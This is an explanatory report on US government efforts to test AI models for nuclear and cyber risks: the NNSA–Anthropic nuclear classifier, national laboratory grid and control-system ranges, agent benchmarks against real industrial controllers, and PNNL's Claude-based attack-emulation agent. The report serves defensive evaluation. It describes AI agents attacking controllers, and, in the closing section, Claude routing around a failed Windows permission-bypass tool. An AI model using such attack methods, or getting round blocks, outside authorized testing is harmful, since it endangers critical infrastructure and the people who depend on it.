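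Hacking was not on that list. It could have come under critical infrastructure, and another part of the order counted help with "powerful offensive cyber operations" among the dangers of advanced models. But the list concerned the "outputs" a model generates, which fits question-and-answer tests better than tests of an agent operating on a network. The department could have asked a model how to black out a city, graded the reply and considered that sufficient. The order's definition of a testbed was also about as broad as the one in the Department of Energy AI Act. It covered any "facility or mechanism" for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing of technology, including tests of chips, models or attacks on a network.

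On 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days, the administration reported that the work was complete. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the department had expanded its testbeds and was using them to evaluate models, especially for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. Three months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) gave a single example of these evaluations, which tested models for risks to nuclear security.

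The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* is mostly about hardware. It counts AI testbeds at seven laboratories, from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, and describes nine kinds of computer hardware in use there. It also reports that staff use the testbeds to red-team models, including on cyber security, and that some of the machines can hold classified data. It gives no results and names no cyber range. The department had been building testbeds of this kind for decades, so some of what it reported under the order was probably equipment it already had.

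President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to develop these tools. But the department kept the machines and could continue testing under its ordinary powers.

### Who was to test what

In 2024 the Departments of Energy and Commerce set out a division of labour in a *Memorandum of Understanding*. The director of NIST signed it on 22 August, although Fu told senators in September that the departments were still negotiating. They announced it on 30 October in the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

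The Energy Department committed to lead both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, and to carry out evaluations for chemical and biological ones. It would tell the Commerce Department which supercomputers and classified cloud testbeds were suitable, and make its "best effort within existing processes" to accommodate requests to use them. Commerce staff with a security clearance and a need to know could learn the conclusions of classified tests.

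Commerce would lead unclassified evaluations for a longer list of dangers, including cyber attacks and loss of control. It would also negotiate with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments. This would spare developers from dealing with two departments at once, a problem S. 4664 had not solved. It also made the laboratories partly dependent on Commerce for access to models, though each department remained free to work with others and the NNSA already had access to Claude.

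Neither department took on classified cyber tests. The agreement created no binding duties and transferred no money, and either side could leave with 30 days' notice.

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, in October 2024. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a way to test quickly and systematically how far models could speed up offensive cyber operations. The NNSA had the same deadline to try to develop a similar way to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Commerce's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for other dangers, including hacking.

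The instructions for nuclear testing were much more detailed than those for cyber. The NNSA was to maintain facilities for classified and unclassified tests, write automated evaluations and keep them up to date, and build an interface for human red teams. It also had to arrange the legal and technical means to move companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely. It had 180 days to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, and had to finish them within 30 days of receiving the model. Testers would evaluate the model as received and, where appropriate, after retraining or other changes that might make it more capable. The department would report to the president at least once a year on what it had found and what needed correcting.

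This plan for testing models was more complete than any in the bills, and most of it would also have suited a cyber programme. The cyber work probably went to the NSA because of the agency's experience of breaking into foreign networks, though Biden's memorandum doesn't give a reason. The section on testing doesn't mention the laboratories' industrial equipment, which would help testers find out what a model could do to a power grid.

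All these deadlines fell after Trump took office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a January 2025 order requiring senior officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. Biden's memorandum still remained formally in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

The new memorandum, NSPM-11, is mainly about speeding up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its public text doesn't assign anyone to test models for nuclear or hacking dangers, although it provides for a classified annex that may do so. The Energy Department is to help willing companies protect their models from theft, which may include joint red-team exercises, and to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission. The department also contributes to a plan for computing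 facilities, which should include "an AI test range for national security use cases" if Congress provides the money. The text doesn't define this range, but since the plan is about giving agencies enough computing power, the range is more likely to be a place to try out the government's own AI than a network for a model to attack.

| Kind of test | Energy–Commerce agreement, August 2024 | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's memorandum, June 2026 (public text) |
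|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy, through the NNSA | not assigned |
| Cyber, unclassified | Commerce leads | Commerce | not assigned |
| Cyber, classified | not assigned | NSA | not assigned |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads unclassified tests; Energy does both kinds | Commerce for unclassified tests; an Energy pilot for classified ones | not assigned |

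The NNSA is therefore no longer under a public presidential order to test models for nuclear risk, but it can continue without one because the agreement with Commerce rests on the departments' own legal powers. The agreement runs until August 2029 unless either department ends it sooner. Executive Order 14409, signed in the same week as Trump's memorandum, covers testing for hacking ability separately.

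### The taskforce

On 20 November 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health as its first members. They were to develop new evaluation methods and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming in areas including cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

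The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten national laboratories as members of the taskforce: the three NNSA laboratories, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Laboratories with expertise in industrial control systems thus had a regular forum with the agency responsible for classified cyber tests. The announcement didn't assign specific tasks to any laboratory or mention funding.

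Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI, to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce (*PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce*, 2024). Baweja expected the group to evaluate models before their release and work out whether people could use them for harm.

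TRAINS continued after the change of president, and CAISI, the AI Safety Institute's successor, now runs it. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. It was also due to evaluate the models that leading companies had agreed to submit before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

### How the NNSA tested Claude

The NNSA's work with Anthropic began in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the pilot started with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the Energy Department already had top secret servers from Amazon's cloud division, so the tests didn't require a supercomputer.

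A company would struggle to run such tests alone. Most of its staff can't see weapons secrets, so they may be unable to tell whether a technical answer is correct, and a question good enough to probe the model's knowledge could reveal some of those secrets. NNSA staff could ask such questions and judge the replies, and they did so for about a year. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude knew or how strictly the NNSA graded its answers.

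Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company could still use the results. The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. The company turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

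The NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more like them, ran the classifier on these and sent the NNSA the results. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

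Those percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2), because every error was a miss, and the misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. In a test of exactly 300 prompts, about 220 would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed about 11. Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80.

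False alarms matter because real attempts to get weapons information are rare. Suppose a company screens 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and ten are dangerous. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find nine or ten real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of heavy news from the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from some Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not given error rates for real traffic.

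Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, dismissed the project as "security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises the argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a fair challenge to the need for the classifier, but a model could also help by collecting and explaining public information, and a classifier that screens conversations would catch some of that. The NNSA measured how much help Claude could give, but the results are secret.

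Khlaaf's objection would be weaker against a cyber test, because much of what an attacker needs to know is public and testers can see whether the agent has taken over the target machine.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership to install OpenAI's o-series models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that Microsoft would help and that researchers from all three NNSA laboratories would share the model. This is the other well-known case of a company's model inside the weapons laboratories, but it was not a safety test.

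Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a secure network in 2025, as it had always planned to do, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). By 28 August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) for national security research. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* mentions studies of how plutonium ages. None of these accounts describes testing whether the model was dangerous.

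Venado is still useful evidence for testing because it shows that a leading developer will let a laboratory run its model on a classified machine. But the launch came about seven months after the announcement, and Biden's memorandum had given the NNSA only 30 days to evaluate a model after receiving it.

A government cloud might be quicker. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) opened one for secret nuclear weapons data, again with Amazon (NNSA, *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment*, 2026). Its first users are Genesis Mission projects, but a similar system could host an AI model during testing.

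### What would carry over to cyber tests

Isolated hosting is the laboratory practice that would transfer best to cyber tests of agents. Most of the harm in the British institute's July 2026 incident came through an open internet connection, which a classified network doesn't have. Testers would have to supply every tool in advance, however, or risk a score that is too low. They would also have to keep the agent away from everything else on the classified network, because an agent in a cyber test is instructed to try to move from one machine to the next, unlike a chatbot answering questions about plutonium.

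Keeping the test content secret would also be valuable, because it would hide the weaknesses of real equipment from attackers. Like the NNSA, a laboratory could give a company a less secret version of what it learned. For example, it could tell a developer that the model is good at using a stolen maintenance password to take control of a pump, without naming the brand of controller.

Building a classifier from such a list would be harder for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to design a bomb, but security staff scan networks and write attack programs every day, often with the same commands that criminals use. A filter strict enough to stop attackers could also block much of the security staff's work.

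Cyber tests would still need cleared experts, but for different work. The NNSA needed people to judge whether Claude's answers were dangerous. In a cyber test, software can check whether an agent has taken over a machine, so the experts would spend their time building the network, watching the run and deciding whether the same attack would work on a real plant. Weapons designers are no better qualified for this than other scientists. The work requires people who know industrial controllers and how to attack them, and who also have clearances if the targets are secret.

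The nuclear project offers little help with testing cyberattacks themselves. Anthropic could run a few hundred prompts through its classifier quickly and repeat the test after every change. Cyber tests are much harder to repeat because an agent needs live targets, tools and hours of work for each attempt. The Department of Energy has moved beyond fixed questions. Its *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, an extension of an earlier Livermore testbed that supports dynamic tests of models and agents for power systems.

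### The security objection

Critics of the Energy Department's role in testing had already warned that foreign spies might steal model weights from the department. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that partnerships with AI companies could endanger the laboratories' own secrets.

The weapons systems are on closed networks, which attackers can still sometimes reach. The surrounding systems, used to prepare data, run scientific models and work with outsiders, are less protected, and each new company or cloud service gives attackers another way in. A spy who can't get into Los Alamos might find some of its data on a partner's servers. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to take sensitive data.

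CSIS also sees a risk of escalation. If Chinese hackers broke into a laboratory system to steal a company's model, American officials might think they were scouting the nuclear arsenal and retaliate much more strongly than they would over commercial theft. CSIS acknowledges that this danger could also deter some attackers, but it is risky to rely on an adversary's fear of being misunderstood.

CSIS nevertheless supports the partnerships, because AI could help the laboratories find faults in the weapons stockpile and detect intrusions. It wants Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. It also recommends strict identity checks for the planned American Science Cloud, a shared store of research data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

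The objection is stronger against joint research than against testing, because research partners pass data back and forth for years. In the NNSA's work with Anthropic, the model went into a closed environment, and the only material publicly known to have come out was a vetted list, some example prompts and comments on the classifier. Anthropic's staff didn't need access to the weapons data. Limiting the work to this kind of testing would leave far fewer connections to attack.

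Testing could bring a hidden flaw in a developer's software into a classified network, and every new model is another delivery to inspect. In a cyber test, the model is also supposed to act like an intruder. Both are good reasons to run cyber tests on a separate network, preferably at a laboratory that doesn't design nuclear weapons. A break-in there would also look less like an attack on the arsenal, which would reduce the danger of escalation.

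## Power-grid and control-system ranges at the laboratories

Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale power grid for experiments, which an AI company is unlikely to build for itself. Several other laboratories have ranges made mostly of software. What a range can show about an AI agent depends on which of its parts are real, emulated or simulated. A real part is a physical device, such as a relay, which detects a fault on a power line and trips a breaker to cut the current. An emulated part is real software running on virtual hardware. A simulated part is a mathematical model, for instance of the voltages in a grid. Many ranges mix these, and a set-up with real controllers wired to a simulated process is called hardware in the loop.

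### Idaho's grid

The Idaho grid has 11 substations, a control centre and 78 miles of transmission lines on an 890-square-mile desert site, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *National Security Test Range Facilities* (2024). One 16.5-mile line is used only for experiments. The 2024 catalogue describes 138-kilovolt lines, while Idaho National Laboratory's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) gives a range of 69 to 345 kilovolts. Staff can isolate and rearrange sections of the grid. The same grid powers the laboratory's site, which has working nuclear reactors, so testers would have to cut an AI agent off completely from the part that supplies the site.

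The laboratory's Controls Laboratory is probably a better place to start. It has separate control systems for oil and gas, chemicals, electricity distribution, transport, water treatment and building ventilation. It can simulate various company networks in front of these systems, so an agent could start on an office network and work towards the equipment. Outside researchers can also connect remotely, so a developer could keep its model on its own servers during a test, although the testers would have to control each additional connection.

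Idaho National Laboratory has also staged attacks on real equipment. In July 2021, its researchers ran a full-scale cyber experiment with a mobile substation and a series of relays. Every year the site hosts Liberty Eclipse, an exercise run by the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER. According to the laboratory's *Testing at Scale*, energy-sector staff practise responding to cyber incidents there in realistic, infrastructure-scale conditions. An exercise like this has live defenders and real equipment, both of which most published tests of AI agents lack.

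Industry, universities and government agencies can use the ranges, but usually at their own expense. Idaho National Laboratory's *Strategic Partnership Projects at INL* (2024) says that outside sponsors cover the full cost, with a 90-day advance payment, and that the laboratory promises only its best effort. The Energy Department must approve each project before it starts. Such projects bring in 25 to 40% of the laboratory's budget, so an agency that wanted to pay for AI tests would be using an established route.

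The work must not compete with private companies. This rule could prevent a test on an ordinary office network, which commercial ranges already offer, but it is unlikely to prevent one on a full-scale grid.

The source of the money also affects who learns the result. Idaho National Laboratory's *Ways to Do Business with INL* (2024) says that when a private company pays for a project, the data count as the company's confidential information, with limited exceptions. So an AI developer could probably commission a test and keep an alarming result to itself. When the sponsor uses federal funds, the government has unlimited rights to the data.

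A third arrangement, the cooperative research agreement, lets a company and the laboratory share the costs. The laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but no money. The results can stay confidential for up to five years, but the company's name cannot be kept confidential, and a summary of the work must be published at the start.

### Emulated ranges at Sandia, Colorado and Oak Ridge

Sandia National Laboratories builds its networks in software. Its *Emulytics* lists several tools, including minimega, which manages large numbers of virtual machines, and SCEPTRE, which adds industrial control systems.

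*SCEPTRE* (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025) explains how the second tool connects computers to a physical process. A simulation calculates the state of the process, such as the voltages in a power system. Virtual controllers read these values as if from sensors and pass them over an emulated network to the control-room software that a real operator would use. If an attacker makes a controller open a breaker, the controller sends the change to the simulation, which calculates the new state that all the other devices then read. Testers can therefore follow an attack from a stolen password to a blackout without endangering any equipment.

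The virtual controllers do what real ones do, but by design they don't copy any manufacturer's product or firmware (the software built into a device). If a test depends on a particular product, testers can connect a real one. Another Sandia tool, phēnix, deploys the whole network automatically, so testers can rebuild the same network after each run. Most network models fit on one mid-sized server.

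SCEPTRE is open source, so a company or a foreign institute can use it without Sandia. But outsiders would lack staff who have spent years modelling pipelines, refineries and railways as well as power grids.

Sandia is already preparing to test AI on emulated energy systems. In STAISYS, a project funded by CESER, researchers will attack energy systems that have AI built into them and measure how well the AI withstands the attacks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*. The project also includes the statistical design of large experiments. Much of this work could be reused to test AI as the attacker.

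The Colorado range belongs to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until December 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Renames NREL “National Lab of the Rockies”* (2025). The laboratory's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* (2026) describes how the range can emulate entire utility networks, using real grid software and protocols with simulated grid physics. Researchers can connect it to large batteries, inverters and other equipment on the laboratory's two campuses. Kuenzli and Cox's *Q&A With Nicholas Ryan* (2023) reports that the connected hardware totals more than 20 megawatts and that the range uses Sandia's phēnix.

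Utilities, technology companies, universities and federal agencies can propose projects at the National Laboratory of the Rockies' range in Colorado. The laboratory lists testing security "with, of, and from artificial intelligence" among the range's uses, and testing security from AI could include an attacking agent. The range also connects to commercial cloud services, which helps researchers study modern utilities, but testers would have to close or closely watch those connections during a run.

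Oak Ridge has published tools for building a virtual control-system network from widely available software and connecting real network switches and protection devices to it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory has also assembled a range for evaluating AI security tools at scale. Livermore has focused more directly on AI in energy systems, with the Mjölnir and Stormbreaker platforms, and Pacific Northwest has used its own range in a trial of Claude.

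| | Idaho | Sandia (SCEPTRE) | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | power lines, substations, relays, industrial controllers | controllers, if the test needs them | batteries, inverters, wind turbines, if the test needs them |
| Emulated or imitated | company networks | networks, control-room software, generic controllers | whole utility networks |
| Simulated | grid behaviour, in some laboratories | the physical process | grid physics |
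| Reset | line crews rearrange equipment | automatic redeployment | automatic redeployment of the virtual parts |
| Users | government, industry and universities, usually as paying sponsors | anyone, since it is open source | partners with an approved project |

### What real equipment adds

The best-known argument for physical testing comes from the Aurora experiment. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory attacked a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator through the digital relay that protected it. They repeatedly opened the breaker between the generator and the grid, then closed it while the two were out of step. Each reconnection wrenched the machine, and within about three minutes it was smoking and ruined.

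An emulated relay would have recorded only that a breaker opened and closed on command. Engineers already knew that reconnecting a generator out of step could damage it, and a good simulation might have predicted the result. But the film of the generator shaking became public that September, and it was much harder to dismiss than a graph would have been.

Real devices also differ from virtual ones in timing. An industrial controller has far less computing power than an office computer and may answer slowly when it receives many requests at once. An agent might mistake a slow reply for a failure and give up, or repeat a command and disrupt the industrial process. Controllers from different manufacturers can also store the same setting in quite different ways, even when they do the same job.

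In a real plant, a separate safety system may shut down the process when the temperature or pressure gets too high. An agent that changes a setting doesn't necessarily cause harm, because the plant may correct the change within seconds. Testers will overestimate the danger if they leave out the safety system, and underestimate it if they assume the system works better than it does.

Emulation seems good enough for some parts of an attack, though. Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues (2023), in *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed*, compared a fully virtual network in minimega with a laboratory at Texas A&M University that had real controllers and relays. They scanned both networks for industrial devices, as an intruder would at the start of an attack, while a detection program looked for signs of the scan. They varied the speed and order of the scans and used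 some connections that lost data. The virtual network matched the physical one closely enough for them to accept it as a model. However, the experiment covered only scanning and didn't use the devices' control logic, so it can't show whether emulation is accurate once an attacker starts changing things.

### AI agents in a digital substation

Two benchmarks from 2026 show why these differences matter for AI agents. One uses emulated devices and the other uses real controllers.

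*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested agents on digital substations, where the protection and control devices communicate over a computer network. It had 81 tasks: 30 on configuration files, 30 on recorded network traffic, and 21 that required the agent to act on a live emulated device. For the live tasks, the software could check whether the agent had changed the device's state.

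The best of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 86.4% of the tasks on average, while the smallest, GPT-5 nano, solved 43.3%. All five did better at reading files than at acting on a live device, and Keppler and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to manipulate live systems without specialised tools.

GPT-5.1 solved 60.1% of the live tasks with only a general command line, and 98.1% when it also had ready-made functions for the industrial protocols. The same functions raised the open-weight model Qwen3.5's score from 25.5% to 82.4%. Most of the failures with the command line alone were therefore due to missing tools, which a serious attacker could write once and reuse. A score of 98.1% also leaves almost no room to measure progress, and GPT-5.1 is no longer one of OpenAI's best models.

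Emulation made the benchmark cheap to run. A typical run cost a few cents at most and took 25 to 65 seconds for the models whose times are given. But Keppler and colleagues warn that emulated devices are no substitute for research on manufacturers' own firmware, and they plan to move some tasks to real hardware.

### AI agents on real controllers

For *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) bought real controllers from four manufacturers and connected each to four simulated processes that involved heating liquids and filling tanks. An agent began with a network connection to the controller and a description of the process, but it was not told how to communicate with the controller or which settings mattered. To succeed, it had to push the process into a specified harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. It had up to 100 actions and one hour.

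Five models each attempted the 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs, and succeeded in 75 (31.3%). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, including at least one in every combination. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. Even GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts for only nine of the 16 combinations, which is another reason not to rely on a single run.

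Most failures came at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never got any valid data from the controller, and 96 of these involved just two of the four controllers. In another 62, it changed a setting that affected the process but couldn't produce and sustain the harmful state. Either the control logic counteracted the change, or the agent got one tank to the right level but lost control of another. Counting an accepted command as success would have put the success rate at 59%, nearly twice the true figure.

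Zhou and colleagues also ran the same processes on a software controller. All 60 of those runs reached a setting that affected the process, compared with 137 of the 240 on real controllers. Of the runs that got that far, 50% succeeded on the software controller and 55% on the real ones. In this case, the software controller made reaching such a setting look much too easy but was a fair guide to how often agents succeeded afterwards.

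The difference can't all be attributed to physical hardware, because the software controller used one common protocol while the real ones used four. On the real controller with the common protocol, agents obtained valid data in 58 of 60 runs. A virtual controller that reproduced a manufacturer's own protocol might have been as hard to use as a real one. But manufacturers don't usually publish their firmware, and generic virtual devices like SCEPTRE's leave out manufacturers' own protocols, so for now the simplest way to include them is to buy the controller.

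The obstacle may not last long. GPT-5.5 got through to all four controllers, and Zhou and colleagues advise plant owners to treat unfamiliar protocols as something that slows an attacker down, rather than as a defence. More detailed readings from the process also helped the agent, raising successes from 38 to 57 across 90 matched pairs of runs. Any laboratory that repeated the test would have to decide how much of the control room's information to give the agent, and report that choice along with the score.

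PLCBench still leaves out much of a real plant. Each agent faced a single controller and started with a connection to it, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. No operator was monitoring the process, and the process was simulated, so the agents could not damage any equipment. A national laboratory could add several connected controllers, an independent safety system and people in the control room.

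### The cost of physical runs

Realism has a price. Sahakian and colleagues list the drawbacks of physical test networks: they are expensive to run, take a long time to set up and can be damaged by an attack. A worked example shows how much these drawbacks limit the number of runs. Suppose each attempt lasts two hours, and compare three set-ups:

| | Emulated network | Real controllers, simulated process | Fully physical rig |
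|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Reset after each run | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours, with an inspection |
| Working hours a week | 168 | 168 | 40, because staff must be present |
| Runs per copy | 77 | 67 | 10 |
| Total runs a week | 1,540 | 268 | 10 |

The numbers of copies and the reset times are assumptions, since the laboratories don't publish them. The middle column is realistic in one respect, because Zhou and colleagues reset their controllers automatically and ran different ones at the same time. Their 240 runs took 118 controller-hours in total, or about half an hour each.

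Damage would reduce the last figure further. If one physical run in 20 broke something that took a 40-hour working week to repair, repairs would add an average of two hours to each run. At six hours per run, the rig could complete between six and seven runs a week.

Comparing three models with 20 attempts each requires 60 runs. These take less than seven hours on the emulated network and about a day and a half on the real controllers. On the physical rig they would take six weeks, or nine if there is damage, and by then one of the developers might have released a new model.

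Fewer runs also mean less certainty. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a result of 10% or 50% would not be surprising. With 1,540 runs, the standard error is about one point.

The middle column is the most interesting because most of the loss comes from the physical process and the people who must watch it, and relatively little from the controllers. Real controllers with a simulated process therefore seem the best choice for most AI tests. Testers could then check a few of the successful attacks by replaying them on the full-scale grid. If an attack that blacked out a simulated town does nothing to a real substation, the simulation needs fixing. The agent should also get a live attempt on the real equipment, because it might get around whatever stopped the replay.

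### Attacks that begin in the office

Many attacks on industrial companies begin in office networks, and some never go further. In 2021, an attack on Colonial Pipeline's office systems led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline, although the attackers did not reach the control system. It is reasonable to ask why anyone should pay for a test grid in the desert when the most useful test is whether an agent can break into an office network.

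Companies and other institutes can run that test without the laboratories. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that supplies commercial ranges, set an AI attacker on professional exercises with more than 20 machines. Without defenders, it took full control of the network in every exercise. When they added AI defenders, the attacker went from capturing all 16 machines in one exercise to capturing none, and in another it captured 45% less. Even defended office networks are therefore available commercially, and building more of them at the laboratories would mostly duplicate existing work.

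But the objection is weaker for the later stages of an attack. It made sense to concentrate on the office network when agents often failed there. Agents now routinely get through undefended office networks, so an industrial company needs to know what they could do next, and that can't be tested on an office range. In its first result on Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview never got past the office computers. To avoid repeating that, testers can start some runs inside the control network, as Zhou and colleagues did, and measure the two stages separately.

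Multiplying the two success rates gives a rough first estimate for the whole attack. If an agent gets through the office network in 50% of runs and causes physical harm in 30% of the runs that start inside the control network, the estimate is 15%. The true figure could be lower, because an agent that has broken in may have set off alarms or used up its budget, or higher, if the agent picks up passwords or plant documents on the way. A few complete runs would show which effect is larger.

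### Capacity for AI tests

No public source shows how much spare time any of these ranges has for testing AI agents. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Electric Grid Test Bed Inventory*, which is meant to help companies find a suitable facility, is based on the facilities' own web pages, and nobody contacted the facilities to check or add to the information. The price of a week on the Idaho grid, typical waiting times and the number of runs each range can handle at once are also unknown.

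It is also unclear what the laboratories would allow an agent to do. Their safety rules were developed for human teams, who can stop when an engineer tells them to. An agent may send its next command within a second, so a hard limit on what it can do to the equipment would have to be built into the rig. An agency that wanted a physical test would have to negotiate these limits, the price and the date with the laboratory.

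## Two working trials: Claude on a simulated water plant, and Livermore's AI testbeds

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude attack a working model of a water treatment plant. They described the trial in January 2026. Lawrence Livermore and CESER, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, then launched two platforms for testing AI in the energy sector, Mjölnir in April 2026 and Stormbreaker in July. All three projects are progress, but none has yet produced a public score for any model's hacking ability.

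### The water plant

PNNL ran the trial at the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a cyber range it operates for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The range consists of scale models of critical infrastructure. Each has industrial control systems like those in real plants, connected to an office network that staff can set up the same way every time. According to PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*, engineers studied real sites and worked with companies to check that the models were accurate.

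The water plant has real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and controllers, according to PNNL, although both PNNL and Anthropic describe the trial as a simulation. The plant uses air in place of the ozone that would treat the water, and LEDs in place of ultraviolet lamps. An attacker who reaches the controllers could make a tank overflow, spoil the treatment or leave the operators unable to tell what is happening.

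The range also includes models of a wastewater plant, a hydroelectric dam, a freight railway and a new seaport at PNNL. Idaho National Laboratory has five more models, two of them electricity substations, according to Ocean Science & Technology's *New Cybersecurity Platform to Protect U.S. Harbors*. CISA uses the range mainly to train people, who practise attacking and defending the models. But Huddleston (2023), in *S9 Presentations*, lists research and testing among its purposes, so AI tests would fit. The Energy Department would presumably need CISA's agreement to run them regularly, because the range serves CISA, which is part of another department.

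### From a written report to a working attack

The trial was about adversary emulation, which means rebuilding a known attack to test defences against it. After a break-in, defenders usually receive a written account of what the attacker did. Turning that account into working commands can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). A team led by data scientist Loc Truong built an agent called ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation) to do most of this work.

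A defender first describes the attack to ALOHA in plain English. The attack can be real or hypothetical, according to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026). Claude then works out the chain of actions, using tools the researchers wrote in advance for common network tasks. The agent works with Caldera, MITRE's open-source program for rehearsing attacks. On its own, Caldera automates some of the work, but people have to enter many settings by hand and fix the errors that appear when they run the attack. ALOHA takes over most of this manual work and tries to correct its own errors.

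Next, ALOHA launches the rebuilt attack against the target system in a sealed, offline environment. The defenders see whether their new protections stop it, strengthen them if necessary, and run the attack again.

Recovering from errors matters a great deal in a long attack. PNNL describes a complex attack as having 20 tactics and 100 steps. If each step worked 99% of the time, all 100 would work in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the agent could retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, the figure would rise to 99%. Real failures are less independent, since a step that fails because of a wrong password will fail again with the same password, so an agent would gain more by trying something different than by only repeating the step.

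Claude did try something different in at least one run. One of the researchers' tools was meant to bypass User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks for permission before a program makes important changes. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the tool sometimes failed, and on one such occasion Claude switched to another known method that worked. Truong added in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that a broken network connection had stopped the agent from downloading a program the researchers had prepared, so it reached the objective without it.

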